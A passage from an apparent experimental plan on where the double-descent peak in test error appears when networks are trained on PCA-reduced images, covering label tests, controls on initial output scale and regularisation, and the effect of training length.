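The third test would use the true labels with the same sets of components. Any movement of the peak beyond that in the second test would probably come from lost information.

In all three, the experimenter should look for the threshold in the training loss and the peak in the test error, using closely spaced widths and several random starts at each width. The total variance of the inputs and the scale of the network's initial output should stay the same throughout, because *A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning* reports that the threshold depends on the initial output scale. The training method and loss should also stay the same, without early stopping or weight decay, which can hide the peak. Running PCA once on images outside the training set and once on the training images would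 separate the effect of a fixed reduction from that of a fitted one.

Training time may affect where the peak appears, because the later components of an image vary little and gradient descent is slow to learn weights along such directions. In a short run, a network with 300 inputs may behave almost as if it had 30, so its peak would be at a larger width than the formula predicts. Repeating the sweep with, say, ten times as many training steps would show whether the peak moves towards the predicted width.
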